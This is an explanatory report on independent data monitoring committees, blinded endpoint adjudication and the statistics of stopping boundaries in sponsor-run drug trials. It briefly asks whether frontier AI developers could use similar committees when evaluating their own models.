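# Independent data monitoring committees and blinded endpoint adjudication in sponsor-run trials, and whether AI developers could use them

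## Why drug trials give some judgments to outside committees

Many large trials of new drugs rely on two committees of outside experts. A data monitoring committee (often called a "data and safety monitoring board") compares the treatment groups' results while the trial is still running and advises the company behind the trial to continue, change or stop it. An adjudication committee (often called a "clinical events committee") decides whether the events that hospitals report, such as heart attacks, meet the trial's definition, without knowing which treatment the patient received. The company's own staff could make both judgments, but the company stands to gain or lose from the answers, and the doctors and regulators who will read the results know that.

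### A trial and its arithmetic

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments at random. The resulting groups are called arms, and because they differ only by chance at the start, a large enough difference between them later is evidence about the treatment. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts, pays for and is legally responsible for the trial. Site investigators are the doctors at each hospital or clinic who treat and follow the patients and report what happens to them.

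A trial is blinded if those involved do not know who is getting which treatment, and open-label if they do. Blinding often means giving the comparison arm a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same as the treatment. Wittes and Schactman point out in *On independent data monitoring committees in oncology clinical trials* that many cancer trials have to be open-label.

An endpoint is an outcome, such as death or heart attack, that a trial counts to compare its groups. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new diabetes drug is safe for the heart. It enrols 10,000 patients, gives half the drug and half a placebo, and follows them for two years. In that time, 250 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo have a heart attack, or about 2.5 and 2.0 heart attacks per 100 patients per year. The hazard ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 1.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Its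 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the counts reasonably well, runs from 1.04 to 1.51. The whole range is above 1, so the trial is evidence of harm, although the increase in the heart attack rate could be as small as 4% or as large as 51%.

The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of events. An interim analysis, which compares the arms before the trial is complete, might find 50 heart attacks on the drug and 40 on placebo. The ratio is again 1.25, but the interval now runs from 0.82 to 1.89, so the drug might be protecting patients or nearly doubling their risk.

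### Two judgments a sponsor has reason to bend

Somebody has to decide what to do about the 50 and the 40. Wittes and Schactman note that a sponsor has a financial incentive to end a trial early if the drug has no effect or a dramatic benefit. Fisher, Roecker and DeMets (2001), in *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center*, describe the same pressure at the end of a trial. After a success, the company hurries to report to regulators. After a neutral or harmful result, it usually moves its people and money to something more promising. A company that has already spent heavily on a drug also has an obvious reason to wait when it sees an early sign of harm, hoping the results will improve.

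Waiting for more data is sometimes the right decision, because an early excess of deaths can shrink as a trial continues. Fleming (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, a set of course slides, gives the figures from VALUE, a trial that compared the blood-pressure drugs valsartan and amlodipine in about 15,000 patients at high cardiovascular risk. By August 2000, 178 patients on valsartan had died, against 141 on amlodipine, a relative risk of 1.25 (the share of patients who died on valsartan divided by the share on amlodipine). By December 2003 the deaths stood at 841 and 818, and the relative risk had fallen to 1.02. The excess of heart attacks on valsartan also shrank, but only from 33% to 17%. In 2000 there were reasonable arguments for both patience and alarm, and in that situation people can easily bend a judgment toward the answer they prefer without lying.

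The other judgment is whether a single event counts, such as whether a patient with chest pain, a slight rise in the blood marker for heart damage and an unclear heart tracing had a heart attack. In the diabetes example, a reviewer who knows which arm each patient is in could go through the doubtful cases and strike out 20 from the drug arm and none from the placebo arm. The count would then be 230 against 200, and the hazard ratio would drop to 1.15, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.39. The evidence of harm would no longer be conclusive by the usual standard. The reviewer would have changed fewer than one in twenty of the 450 events, and could perhaps defend each decision on its own.

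Now suppose a reviewer who does not know which arm each patient was in removes 20 doubtful cases. If the doubtful cases are spread in proportion to the rest, about 11 come from the drug arm and 9 from the placebo arm. That leaves 239 against 191, still a ratio of 1.25. This reviewer may be wrong about individual patients just as often, but has no way to make the mistakes favor one arm.

### Opposite rules of information

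So the second judgment is safest with people who cannot see the arms. The first is impossible for them.

*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains why drug trials give some judgments to outside committees. For a few kinds of injury, such as agranulocytosis (a collapse in the number of certain white blood cells) and Stevens-Johnson syndrome (a severe blistering skin reaction), a single case points to the drug as the cause. But some older patients will have heart attacks whatever they are taking, so the only way to tell whether the drug was to blame is to compare heart attack rates between the trial's arms.

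Fisher and colleagues give an example from their work as independent statisticians, who prepare interim results by arm for a monitoring committee. The trial tested whether a haemoglobin solution reduced deaths within 28 days among severely injured patients in shock. An emergency doctor would not be surprised by the death of such a patient. But before the first planned interim analysis, with very little data, the statisticians saw more deaths among patients who had received the solution, and they told the committee. At the committee's request, the sponsor contacted every site, and within 72 hours the statisticians had new data to analyse. The trial suspended enrolment 24 days later.

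These comparisons are not shown to everyone because, according to Wittes and Schactman, knowing interim results can affect how doctors care for patients in the trial, how staff collect data and which new patients join. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives a separate reason for keeping them from the sponsor. Long trials sometimes need changes, for instance because another study has just reported. If the sponsor has not seen the interim comparison, it can change its trial without anyone suspecting that it did so to rescue a bad result. The secrecy therefore also applies to open-label trials, where each doctor knows what his or her own patients are taking but usually only the monitoring committee and its statistician see the totals by arm.

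Unlike monitoring committees, adjudicators should typically be blind to treatment, even in open-label trials, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard. For this reason, the FDA's 2024 draft recommends that a monitoring committee not adjudicate endpoints. Its members have seen which treatment is ahead so far, and they would find it hard to ignore this when deciding whether a patient's chest pain counts as an endpoint.

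A sponsor that wants both protections therefore needs two groups of people. *Efficacy and safety of rivaroxaban plus clopidogrel versus aspirin plus clopidogrel*, the protocol for a trial of blood-thinning drugs in patients with both heart disease and digestive disease, describes both groups. Cardiologists and gastroenterologists who do not know which treatment each patient received classify every reported event, and a separate independent board reviews the events as they accumulate and may recommend changing or ending the trial.

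### One heart attack, from the hospital to the regulator

Several other bodies are involved in a trial, and they are easily confused. Suppose a 68-year-old woman in the blinded diabetes trial arrives at hospital with chest pain, and the running totals are 50 heart attacks on the drug and 40 on placebo.

The site investigator treats her and reports the event to the sponsor. Most companies have a safety team that reads such reports. If the team concludes that an event is serious, unexpected and reasonably likely to be due to the drug, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA. A single heart attack in a 68-year-old will rarely meet those criteria. The investigator doesn't know which treatment she was taking, and the safety team usually doesn't either.

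Her hospital's ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) weighed the trial's risks against its expected benefits before any patient enrolled, and it continues to review them. It hears about events at the sites it oversees but generally does not see results broken down by treatment arm. A trial may have dozens of ethics committees, each responsible for its own patients, and one monitoring committee for all patients.

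Meanwhile her file goes to the adjudication committee. It may include laboratory results, scans and a physical description. If she had died, it might also have included an autopsy report. The members compare the file with the definition in the trial's protocol and decide that she had a heart attack. They do not consider why she had it, and they have no say in whether the trial continues.

The verdict enters the trial's database, which contains no treatment assignments in the arrangement that Fisher and colleagues describe. The independent statistician receives the list of assignments separately, once, before the trial starts, and then receives copies of the data at intervals. The patient's heart attack can be counted as the fifty-first on the drug only after the statistician combines the two.

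The monitoring committee reviews that figure in a closed session, alongside the other harms and any benefit from the drug, and makes a recommendation. Wittes and Schactman advise committees to tell the sponsor as little as possible; often "continue the trial as planned" is enough. The recommendation may go first to a steering committee, which some sponsors appoint to design and run the trial and which usually includes investigators and sponsor representatives. The steering committee may know the total of 91 heart attacks, and may act if that is lower than planned, but it should never see the split between 51 and 40.

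The monitoring committee only advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision on stopping the trial. Under the international standard, the sponsor also keeps ultimate responsibility for patients' safety and the reliability of the data, even when it contracts out tasks. The regulator may review the trial's plan before it starts, and it receives safety reports during the trial. It does not normally attend the meetings where the trial's arms are compared, but it judges the complete results when the company applies to sell the drug.

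### How the committees began

The US National Heart Institute, a government research agency, started its first randomised trials at multiple hospitals in 1951 (Halperin, DeMets and Ware, 1990, *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*). In the 1960s, the Coronary Drug Project made oversight a pressing question. It compared five drugs that alter blood fats with placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack, at 53 clinical sites. *Monitoring Committees*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, recounts that the project had a policy board of respected scientists from outside the trial, but that the institute was unsure how best to run such a large trial and asked a group led by Bernard Greenberg for advice.

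The Greenberg Report, written in May 1967 but not published in a journal until 1988, said that a board of senior scientists who contribute no data to the study was "almost essential". It also asked for a way to end a trial early if the data answered the question sooner than expected or it became clear that the trial would never answer it. The institute was to end a trial early only if outside consultants recommended it. As the FDA later summarised the reasoning, somebody had to watch the interim results for the patients' sake, and the people who had designed and were running the trial might not read them objectively.

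Funders adopted separate monitoring committees at different times. Until 1968 the investigators in the Coronary Drug Project received the accumulating outcome data. In April of that year the policy board recommended ending this and creating a safety monitoring committee. By later standards that committee was hardly independent. Only one of its first members, a statistician, came from outside. The rest were institute staff, staff of the centre that handled the data, the chairman of the steering committee and the head of the laboratory that read the heart tracings. Other outsiders joined later. Essentially all the multi-hospital trials that the institute funded afterwards had a separate committee to review outcomes, and other public funders set up their own versions. According to Fleming, the committees spread to publicly funded cancer trials in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

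Companies began using data monitoring committees later, mostly from the 1990s. The FDA's 2006 guidance gives several reasons. More company trials had death or serious illness as an endpoint, and more were run jointly with government agencies that often required a monitoring committee. Scientists had also become more aware of how stopping a trial early can bias its result, and ethics committees were worried about patient safety in trials spread over many hospitals.

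In a government trial, one coordinating centre, often at a university, both collected and analysed the data. This arrangement did not fit companies exactly, because a company that will later apply for approval wants to collect the data itself, or through a contractor, in the form regulators require. Fisher and colleagues describe a solution that they trace to a trial of the heart drug metoprolol. The company's side took over data collection, and an outside group of statisticians did the interim analysis. *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees* (DeMets, Califf and colleagues, 2004) calls the monitoring committee the standard approach for many phase III trials, the large late-stage trials on which approval usually depends. Blinded adjudication has also become routine in heart research. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular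 pharmacologic trials* (2015) reports that sponsors regularly commission independent committees for it.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in a position similar to a drug trial sponsor's. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, decide what ambiguous results mean, and stand to lose if the answer delays a release. Whether they should use similar committees depends first on whether the committees work in drug trials. The evidence below starts with rules and statistical theory, which can show only what a committee ought to do. Case histories and surveys show what some committees have done. Comparisons of central with local judgments across many trials, and one trial whose events a second team judged again, come closer to testing whether the committees work. The AI companies' own documents and record follow.

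## What the rules require of a data monitoring committee

US law requires a data monitoring committee only for emergency research that enrols some patients without their consent. An ethics committee may approve such a trial only if it has an independent monitoring committee and meets several other conditions. In every other trial, the sponsor must monitor safety but can choose how. The rest of what American regulators have written about these committees is guidance. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means something is recommended but not required.

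Sponsors have a good reason to follow the advice anyway, since the same agency will later judge whether the trial's results are credible. But the guidance describes what regulators and experienced trialists think a good committee looks like. It is weak evidence of how committees work in practice, because a sponsor could follow all of it on paper and still appoint members who never ask hard questions.

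### Which documents are in force

The FDA's guidance of March 2006 is still in effect. The agency published a draft replacement in February 2024 and took comments until April. In July 2026 it still described the draft on its website as neither final nor in effect, and in September 2026 it listed the 2006 guidance as final. Where the two differ, the 2006 guidance formally applies, but the draft gives a better idea of what the agency now thinks. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) compare the two texts in *How to Run DMC?*, a post on a blog about FDA law, and advise sponsors to consider the draft without waiting for a final version.

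The main international text is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), mentioned earlier in its European version. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common standards so that one country's regulator can accept trial data from another country. The guideline covers the whole conduct of a trial, from consent to computer systems, and has no separate section on monitoring committees, so most of the detail below comes from the FDA.

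ICH is also drafting a guideline on adaptive trials, whose plans allow for changes in response to interim data, such as dropping one of several doses. The draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), known as E20, went out for public consultation in June 2025. Under the draft, sponsors should supply records of the monitoring committee's deliberations, including its discussions of planned changes, according to *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The draft does not cover unplanned changes, such as a protocol amendment that the committee proposes. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator's account of ICH's June 2026 assembly, mentions only one final guideline, an annex to E6(R3) that the assembly adopted.

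The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US group that works by consensus among experts from different sectors involved in clinical trials, offers more practical advice. CTTI (2025) includes recommendations on matters the FDA does not cover, such as holding committee meetings in a neutral location that is not particularly luxurious.

### Which trials need one

The FDA's advice on when to set up a committee first became softer and then broader. FDA's *On the Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2001), the draft of the 2006 guidance, said sponsors should set one up for any controlled trial with death or major illness as a primary or secondary endpoint. In 2006 the FDA "generally recommended" committees for such trials, but added that most clinical studies did not need one and that sponsors should limit their use because committees cost money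 and complicate a trial. It considered them suitable for trials in fragile patients, trials of treatments with suspected serious side effects, and trials in which a striking interim result might make it unethical to continue.

The 2024 draft is much less discouraging. The FDA now "strongly recommends" a committee if participants are at risk of serious illness or death, and also describes uses in rare diseases and early-phase trials. A committee may still add little to a short trial, which can finish before the members have time to meet. If the safety concerns are serious enough, the sponsor can build in pauses, for instance before each dose increase, so that the committee reviews one group of patients before the next group starts.

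Both the FDA and CTTI expect the committee to be outside the sponsor's organisation but leave some room for internal review. CTTI defines an internal committee as one that does the same work within the sponsor's organisation, and notes many of its recommendations may also apply to internal committees. It gives no test for when an internal committee is good enough. In 2006 the FDA expected that early studies would seldom need an independent committee, partly because the sponsor and investigators in them usually know the results as they come in.

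The 2024 draft also describes a safety team, which is a different kind of group and may consist of the sponsor's own staff. The team compares harms by treatment arm, often across several trials of one drug, and advises on whether the sponsor needs to report a danger to the FDA. Its members must be separate from the people running the trial, and they should not see whether the drug works. A monitoring committee has to see both harms and benefits to weigh them.

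One passage of the draft confuses the two groups. It names a monitoring committee as one possible reviewer of safety data, then advises keeping such reviewers blind to efficacy data. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that several companies complained about the passage. AdvaMed, the trade association for medical device makers, objected that the FDA had given no reason for this advice. The drug company Regeneron asked the agency to make clear that a monitoring committee may see efficacy data, as the rest of the draft implies. PhRMA, the drug companies' association, argued instead that some committees may not need to evaluate efficacy at all, and wanted the question settled in each trial's charter. Because the sponsor often drafts the charter, this would give it a way to appoint a committee that sees only safety data.

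### Who may serve

The FDA's 2006 guidance allows a committee to have as few as three members, while its 2024 draft gives no minimum. Most committees consist of doctors from the relevant specialty and at least one biostatistician who knows how to analyse data repeatedly as they accumulate. A trial with unusually high risks may also need a medical ethicist, and a long trial may need extra members because people drop out. Experience on earlier committees matters most for the chair, and the 2024 draft adds that the chair should usually know the FDA's regulatory requirements too. CTTI encourages sponsors to include at least one newcomer, who can learn from the others.

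The sponsor chooses the monitoring committee's members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. It also pays their fees and expenses, and often appoints the chair. The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that committees "are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", and it treats independence as a matter of degree.

Candidates should be excluded if they have a financial interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect, such as a large shareholding. Members should also have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their committee fee, and the 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. The FDA does not say how much money counts as substantial, and a consultant whose contract ended last year could still serve because the relationship is no longer "ongoing".

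Conflicts of interest can also be non-financial. In 2006 the FDA advised against appointing the trial's own investigators, who might change which patients they recruit once they know the interim results. It also warned about people with close relationships with investigators or the sponsor's employees. A doctor known for strong views on the treatments has what the agency calls an intellectual conflict of interest and is usually not suitable either. Serving on another committee for a related or competing drug does not automatically disqualify someone, but the sponsor should find out about it.

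The FDA concedes in both texts that these rules together can exclude many of the people who know most about a disease. PhRMA told the agency that there are too few qualified people for the growing number of committees and asked for flexibility. According to Hayes, the Korean company Samsung Bioepis made the same point about rare diseases and suggested relying more on disclosure. CTTI already relies on disclosure for minor ties, such as having served on a committee for the same sponsor several years earlier. Members report new ties at each meeting and may have to resign over a serious one.

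The shortage is a fair objection for rare diseases, where every doctor who has treated the disease may already have an opinion on the treatment. But disclosure is a limited remedy, because under CTTI's scheme a member tells the sponsor and the other members about a tie, and that tie may be with the sponsor itself.

The FDA's 2006 guidance suggested that some committees could include a person with the disease, or a close relative, who was not taking part in the trial. Tobolowsky and colleagues noticed that the 2024 draft omits this advice, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the FDA to restore it.

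### One interim review, step by step

In the diabetes trial with 51 heart attacks on the drug and 40 on placebo, the committee's work should have begun with a charter, before the first patient enrolled. Either the sponsor or the committee drafts the charter, and the other agrees to it. It sets out how often the committee meets, who may attend, how many members make a quorum and who sees which data. The members also review the statistical plan, including any stopping boundaries. The FDA may ask to read the charter, and wants it in place before anyone analyses interim results, so that nobody can later suspect the sponsor of changing the procedure to suit the data.

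Suppose the charter provides for a review every six months. On a set date, the sponsor's data staff or contractor sends the independent statistician a copy of all the data collected so far, known as a data cut. CTTI also recommends scheduled transfers between reviews, so that the statistician has reasonably recent data when the committee has an urgent question. The adjudicators may not yet have ruled on some recent heart attacks. The committee may look at the raw reports of these anyway, because they could reveal a danger months before the adjudicators finish.

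The statistician prepares two reports. The open report, which the sponsor receives, has figures for the whole trial, such as how many patients have enrolled, how many have dropped out and how late the hospitals are with their forms. The closed report compares deaths, heart attacks and other outcomes by arm, and only the committee receives it. A common precaution is to label the arms "Group A" and "Group B" and send the key separately, in case a copy is lost.

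The FDA thinks the committee should know which arm took the drug, though some people have argued that hiding this would keep its members objective. The FDA's reason is that the same numbers call for different decisions depending on which arm they come from. If the arm with 51 heart attacks took the drug, the committee may be seeing an early sign of harm, and it can reasonably act on less evidence than it would need to declare a benefit. If that arm took the placebo, the drug may be working, and the committee would usually wait for stronger evidence. Some side effects also reveal which arm took the drug, so hiding the arms would mean labeling them with different codes for those side effects than for other results. The committee then couldn't weigh the drug's harms against its benefits.

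The meeting starts with an open session. The sponsor's representatives can attend, along with investigators, the steering committee and sometimes FDA staff. They discuss recruitment and the quality of the data, and the sponsor may bring news of other trials. They then leave, and the closed session begins with only the members and the independent statistician in the room. The statistician presents the comparison but is not a member and has no vote. (The biostatistician on the committee is a different person, and does.)

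CTTI thinks the members should be able to arrange another analysis or an extra meeting without notifying the sponsor. A company that heard about an emergency meeting on heart attacks could guess much of the result. Some sponsors insist on sending someone to the closed session despite the risks, and the FDA's 2006 advice is that the members should then be able to hold a further session alone.

The FDA does not prescribe a voting rule. The charter should name the voting members and define the quorum, and the chair's role is to lead the others toward consensus. Committees most often recommend continuing the trial as designed. They can also advise the sponsor to stop the trial, suspend enrolment until an uncertainty is resolved, or make a change such as lowering the dose, excluding patients at particular risk or telling participants about a new danger. When a committee recommends a change, it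 gives its reasons and only the data the sponsor needs to decide. CTTI advises sending the recommendation to senior people with the authority to act on it, not to the staff who run the trial day to day.

The committee keeps separate minutes of the open and closed sessions. The closed-session minutes generally stay with the committee, or with the group that prepares its reports, until the trial ends. The FDA may then ask for them and for the data behind each interim analysis.

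The sponsor can reject the committee's advice. CTTI recommends that the two sides first try to resolve a disagreement. If they fail, the sponsor decides, then sends its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to regulators and ethics committees. Those bodies may act on their own assessment. The FDA wrote in 2006 that it would "rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make".

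The law adds some weight to the committee's advice when a recommendation concerns an excess of serious, unexpected harm. The sponsor must then investigate whether it has to report the finding. If the sponsor concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the harm, it must inform the FDA and all the trial's investigators, but that judgment is left to the sponsor. The FDA asks but does not require sponsors to tell it about every safety recommendation, whether or not the harm was serious. A monitoring committee therefore has very little power to stop a trial against the sponsor's wishes. If the sponsor follows CTTI's advice on disagreements, however, the committee can put a written objection in front of people who do have that power.

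The FDA may want closer contact with the committees. In 2006 it expected to approach a committee only in rare cases and on urgent matters. Tobolowsky and colleagues point out that the 2024 draft has no such restriction, and that it asks that charters include procedures for telling the agency when a member joins or leaves, and why. These procedures could protect a member the sponsor finds troublesome, because the sponsor would have to explain the removal.

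### Who should employ the statistician

The independent statistician knows the interim comparison before the committee does, and regulators and trialists have disagreed about whether this person may work for the sponsor. Traditionally, the trial's primary statistician, who helped design and manage the trial, also prepared the results for the committee. The argument for this arrangement is that the primary statistician understands how the trial collects its data and where they are unreliable, and can answer the committee's questions immediately. A statistician from outside the trial may prepare correct tables without noticing anomalies in the data.

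The argument against it is that information can leak. Suppose that two years into the diabetes trial another company publishes a surprising result, and the sponsor's team meets to discuss changing the endpoint. The primary statistician is the only person there who knows about the 51 and the 40, and those numbers will influence any opinion the statistician offers. The FDA observes that silence may not help either, because a facial expression can reveal something, or colleagues may believe that it did. The problem is worse if the company is about to make a large investment and one of its employees knows whether the drug seems to be working.

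In its 2001 draft guidance, the FDA said that the statistician preparing the committee's reports should ideally be independent of both the sponsor and the investigators. At a public meeting that November, Thomas Fleming of the University of Washington suggested using two statisticians. One would stay blind to the results and advise the sponsor on design, and the other would see the results and report to the committee, according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet (*FDA Data Monitoring Cmte. Final Guidance Will Detail Role Of Statistician*).

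The final 2006 text is more accommodating. The FDA generally discourages sponsors from having their own employees do the interim analysis, but accepts it if secure procedures keep the results from everyone else in the company. The agency says that the traditional arrangement has mostly worked well, but that problems arise in the infrequent cases when someone wants to change the protocol partway through the trial. It also acknowledges that an outside statistician under contract to the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

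The FDA's 2024 draft omits the passage about employees with secure procedures. The agency considers a trial best protected when the statisticians who prepare the unblinded data are external to the sponsor and take no part in discussions about changing the design, though it still wants them to know the trial well. PhRMA replied that this may be unnecessary in early-phase trials, which are often exploratory and in which the sponsor's own team needs the data throughout. That seems right for such trials, since hiding results from one employee achieves little when the rest of the team already has them.

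For large late trials, the risk of leaks is a stronger argument for using outside statisticians than their unfamiliarity with the trial is against it, because they can learn the protocol but employees can't forget interim results they have seen. CTTI recommends giving the outside statisticians an in-depth introduction to the trial before it enrols anyone, and having the lead statistician attend every committee meeting. The FDA now clearly prefers outside statisticians, although the guidance in force still allows a sponsor to keep the work in-house with good safeguards.

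### Contracts and indemnity

Members usually also sign agreements with the sponsor, which can matter as much as the charter. The FDA suggests written confidentiality agreements before the trial begins. Confidentiality protects the trial while it is running, but a broadly worded clause could also stop a member from telling a regulator that the sponsor had ignored the committee's advice. CTTI expects direct contact between committees and regulators to be rare and wants the charter to define how it would happen. This would at least give a worried member a recognised route.

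An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's legal costs and damages. A patient injured in a trial might sue committee members for letting it continue, and a shareholder might sue them for stopping it. A member without indemnity has a personal reason to recommend whichever option seems less likely to lead to a lawsuit. An indemnity that excludes negligence protects members much less than it seems to, because an injured patient would probably allege negligence. A contract could even require members to cover the sponsor's losses.

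The FDA's 2024 draft guidance contains no advice on protecting committee members from legal liability. The suggested attachments to CTTI's model charter include a confidentiality agreement and a conflict-of-interest statement, but no indemnity agreement. ICH's guideline has a section on insurance and indemnification, but the section's title mentions only participants and investigators. Members therefore have to negotiate their protection with the sponsor whose trial they will monitor.

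## Why the boundary for harm differs from the boundary for benefit

Each time the committee reviews the diabetes trial, every six months, it compares the same two arms, and each comparison is another chance for luck to produce a convincing difference. Stopping boundaries exist mainly to control that risk. Most of the theory behind them concerns the error of concluding that a useless drug works. But the committee also has to decide how much evidence of harm is enough to stop the trial, and many statisticians think it should require less than it would for benefit.

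### How repeated looks mislead

Statisticians express the difference between two arms as a z statistic, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone typically produces). For two arms of equal size, z is approximately the difference between the two event counts divided by the square root of their total. With 51 heart attacks on the drug and 40 on placebo, z is 11 divided by the square root of 91, or about 1.15. If a drug has no effect, z falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 5% of the time. When a trial has a single analysis at the end, statisticians conventionally treat any z outside that range as a real difference.

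The 5% holds only for that single analysis. If a committee looks repeatedly at equal intervals, the chance that a drug with no effect passes 1.96 at least once is 8.3% with two looks, 14.2% with five and 24.8% with twenty, according to University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues that put the chance at 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000. Five separate trials would give at least one false positive 22.6% of the time. The chance is lower with five looks at one trial because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones.

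A sponsor that watched its own trial and could stop it at any time would have a good chance of appearing to prove that an ineffective drug works, even if every number it published was correct.

### Three ways to draw the line

The remedy is to require a larger z at each look, so that the chances of crossing add up to about 5% over the whole trial, or 2.5% in each direction. Statisticians proposed three well-known boundaries for this in the 1970s. Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts very high and falls. The Haybittle–Peto boundary is 3 at every interim look and returns to the usual 1.96 at the end, although *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives Peto's interim figure as 3.5.

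The table applies them to a trial that will end after 250 deaths, with an analysis after every 50. The z values come from the University of Washington. The splits in brackets are derived from the square-root approximation, and each shows the most even division of deaths between the arms that would cross that boundary.

| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
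| 1 | 50 | 2.41 (34–16) | 4.56 (42–8) | 3.00 (36–14) |
| 2 | 100 | 2.41 (63–37) | 3.23 (67–33) | 3.00 (65–35) |
| 3 | 150 | 2.41 (90–60) | 2.63 (92–58) | 3.00 (94–56) |
| 4 | 200 | 2.41 (118–82) | 2.28 (117–83) | 3.00 (122–78) |
| 5 | 250 | 2.41 (145–105) | 2.04 (142–108) | 1.96 (141–109) |

Pocock's boundary makes it fairly easy to stop early, but it sets a stricter threshold at the final analysis than a trial with no interim looks would face. A final split of 143 to 107 gives a z of 2.28, which would be a clear success without interim looks but is a failure under Pocock's rule. The sponsor has to enrol more patients to make up for the stricter threshold. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

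A stranger problem with Haybittle–Peto is that a trial can come to count as proof of benefit after new results that favor placebo. Suppose 121 patients on placebo and 79 on the drug have died by the fourth look. That difference falls just short of the boundary for stopping early, so the trial continues. Of the next 50 deaths, 30 are on the drug and 20 on placebo. The final count is 141 deaths on placebo to 109 on the drug, and the trial now counts as proof that the drug saves lives.

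The O'Brien–Fleming rule avoids this because it requires the same excess of deaths at every look, 34 in this trial. After 50 deaths, that excess is almost impossible to reach. After 250, it is only slightly larger than it would need to be if the trial had no interim looks. A review by Stevely and colleagues (2015), cited in *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026), found that about 61% of published trials with planned interim analyses of this kind used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries or close relatives.

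### When the committee doesn't meet on schedule

These boundaries assume a fixed number of looks at the data at equal intervals, but committees meet when their members are available. This problem came up in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with placebo in 3,837 patients. Its committee planned seven meetings and used the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the sixth meeting, z was 2.82 and the boundary was 2.23, and after long discussion the committee recommended stopping the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the committee had scheduled its meetings by the calendar rather than by the number of deaths. Nobody could say exactly what the boundary would have been if the committee had called an extra meeting.

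Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, offered a solution. Instead of fixing the boundary values in advance, the trial's designers fix how much of the permitted 2.5% error the committee may use up, or "spend", by any point in the trial. The most popular formula gives boundaries close to O'Brien–Fleming's:

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24 / √t)]

Here t is the fraction of the planned number of deaths that has occurred, α(t) is the total error the committee may have used by then, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At t = 1, α(t) is the full 2.5%.

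The University of Washington slides give an example of a trial with 200 planned deaths. The committee first meets after 58 deaths, so t is 0.29, and the formula allows a false-positive chance of only 0.003%. A drug with no effect has that chance of reaching a z of 4.00, so 4.00 is the boundary. The next meeting comes after 110 deaths, when the formula allows a total false-positive chance of 0.25% across both meetings, which puts the second boundary at 2.81. The final boundary is 1.97. A different formula, α(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t), approximates Pocock's boundary and would have allowed about 1% by the first meeting.

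A committee could exploit this flexibility by scheduling extra looks whenever the result came close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that this has very little effect with the usual spending functions, even if the committee more than doubles the number of looks after seeing a strong trend. In the worst case that Proschan and colleagues could construct, deliberately abusing a spending function could double the error rate, but the most popular functions are much harder to abuse.

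### A weaker standard for harm

All of these boundaries can be symmetric, with the line for harm as far away as the line for benefit. In *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical-Trials*, DeMets and Ware (1982) proposed that trials comparing a treatment with placebo keep the strict O'Brien–Fleming line for benefit but make it easier to stop if the treatment looks ineffective or harmful.

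Suppose the trial with 250 planned deaths uses O'Brien–Fleming for benefit and Pocock's 2.41 for harm. At the second look 100 patients have died, 63 in one arm and 37 in the other, so z is 26/10, or 2.6. If the 63 were taking the drug, the result has crossed the harm boundary and the committee should consider stopping. If they were taking the placebo, the result is well short of the benefit boundary of 3.23 and the trial continues. From the fourth look on, 2.41 would be harder to cross than the benefit boundary, so a real plan would lower the harm boundary over time as well. The committee can apply such a rule only if it knows which arm is which, as the FDA recommends.

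The ethical argument starts from what the patients agreed to. Wittes and Schactman observe that people rarely join a trial to prove that a treatment is harmful. They treat the consent form as a compact, and patients should be told if the risks turn out to be larger than it described. If a new drug looks promising, patients on placebo are no worse off than they would have been without the trial, but if it looks deadly, patients on the drug are worse off because they joined.

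There is also a scientific reason to require stronger evidence for benefit than for harm. Evidence of benefit has to be strong enough to convince regulators and doctors to give the drug to perhaps millions of people, and to outweigh side effects that nobody has discovered yet. Evidence of harm often only has to show that the drug isn't worth pursuing. In the example, 63 of the first 100 deaths were among patients on the drug, so continuing would be nearly pointless. The trial could end with proof of benefit only if at least 105 of the remaining 150 deaths were in the control group. Even if the drug reduced deaths by a third, the chance of that would be only about 1%.

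Both arguments are weaker for a drug that doctors already prescribe, because patients outside the trial are taking it too, and a shaky finding of harm may not persuade their doctors to stop prescribing it.

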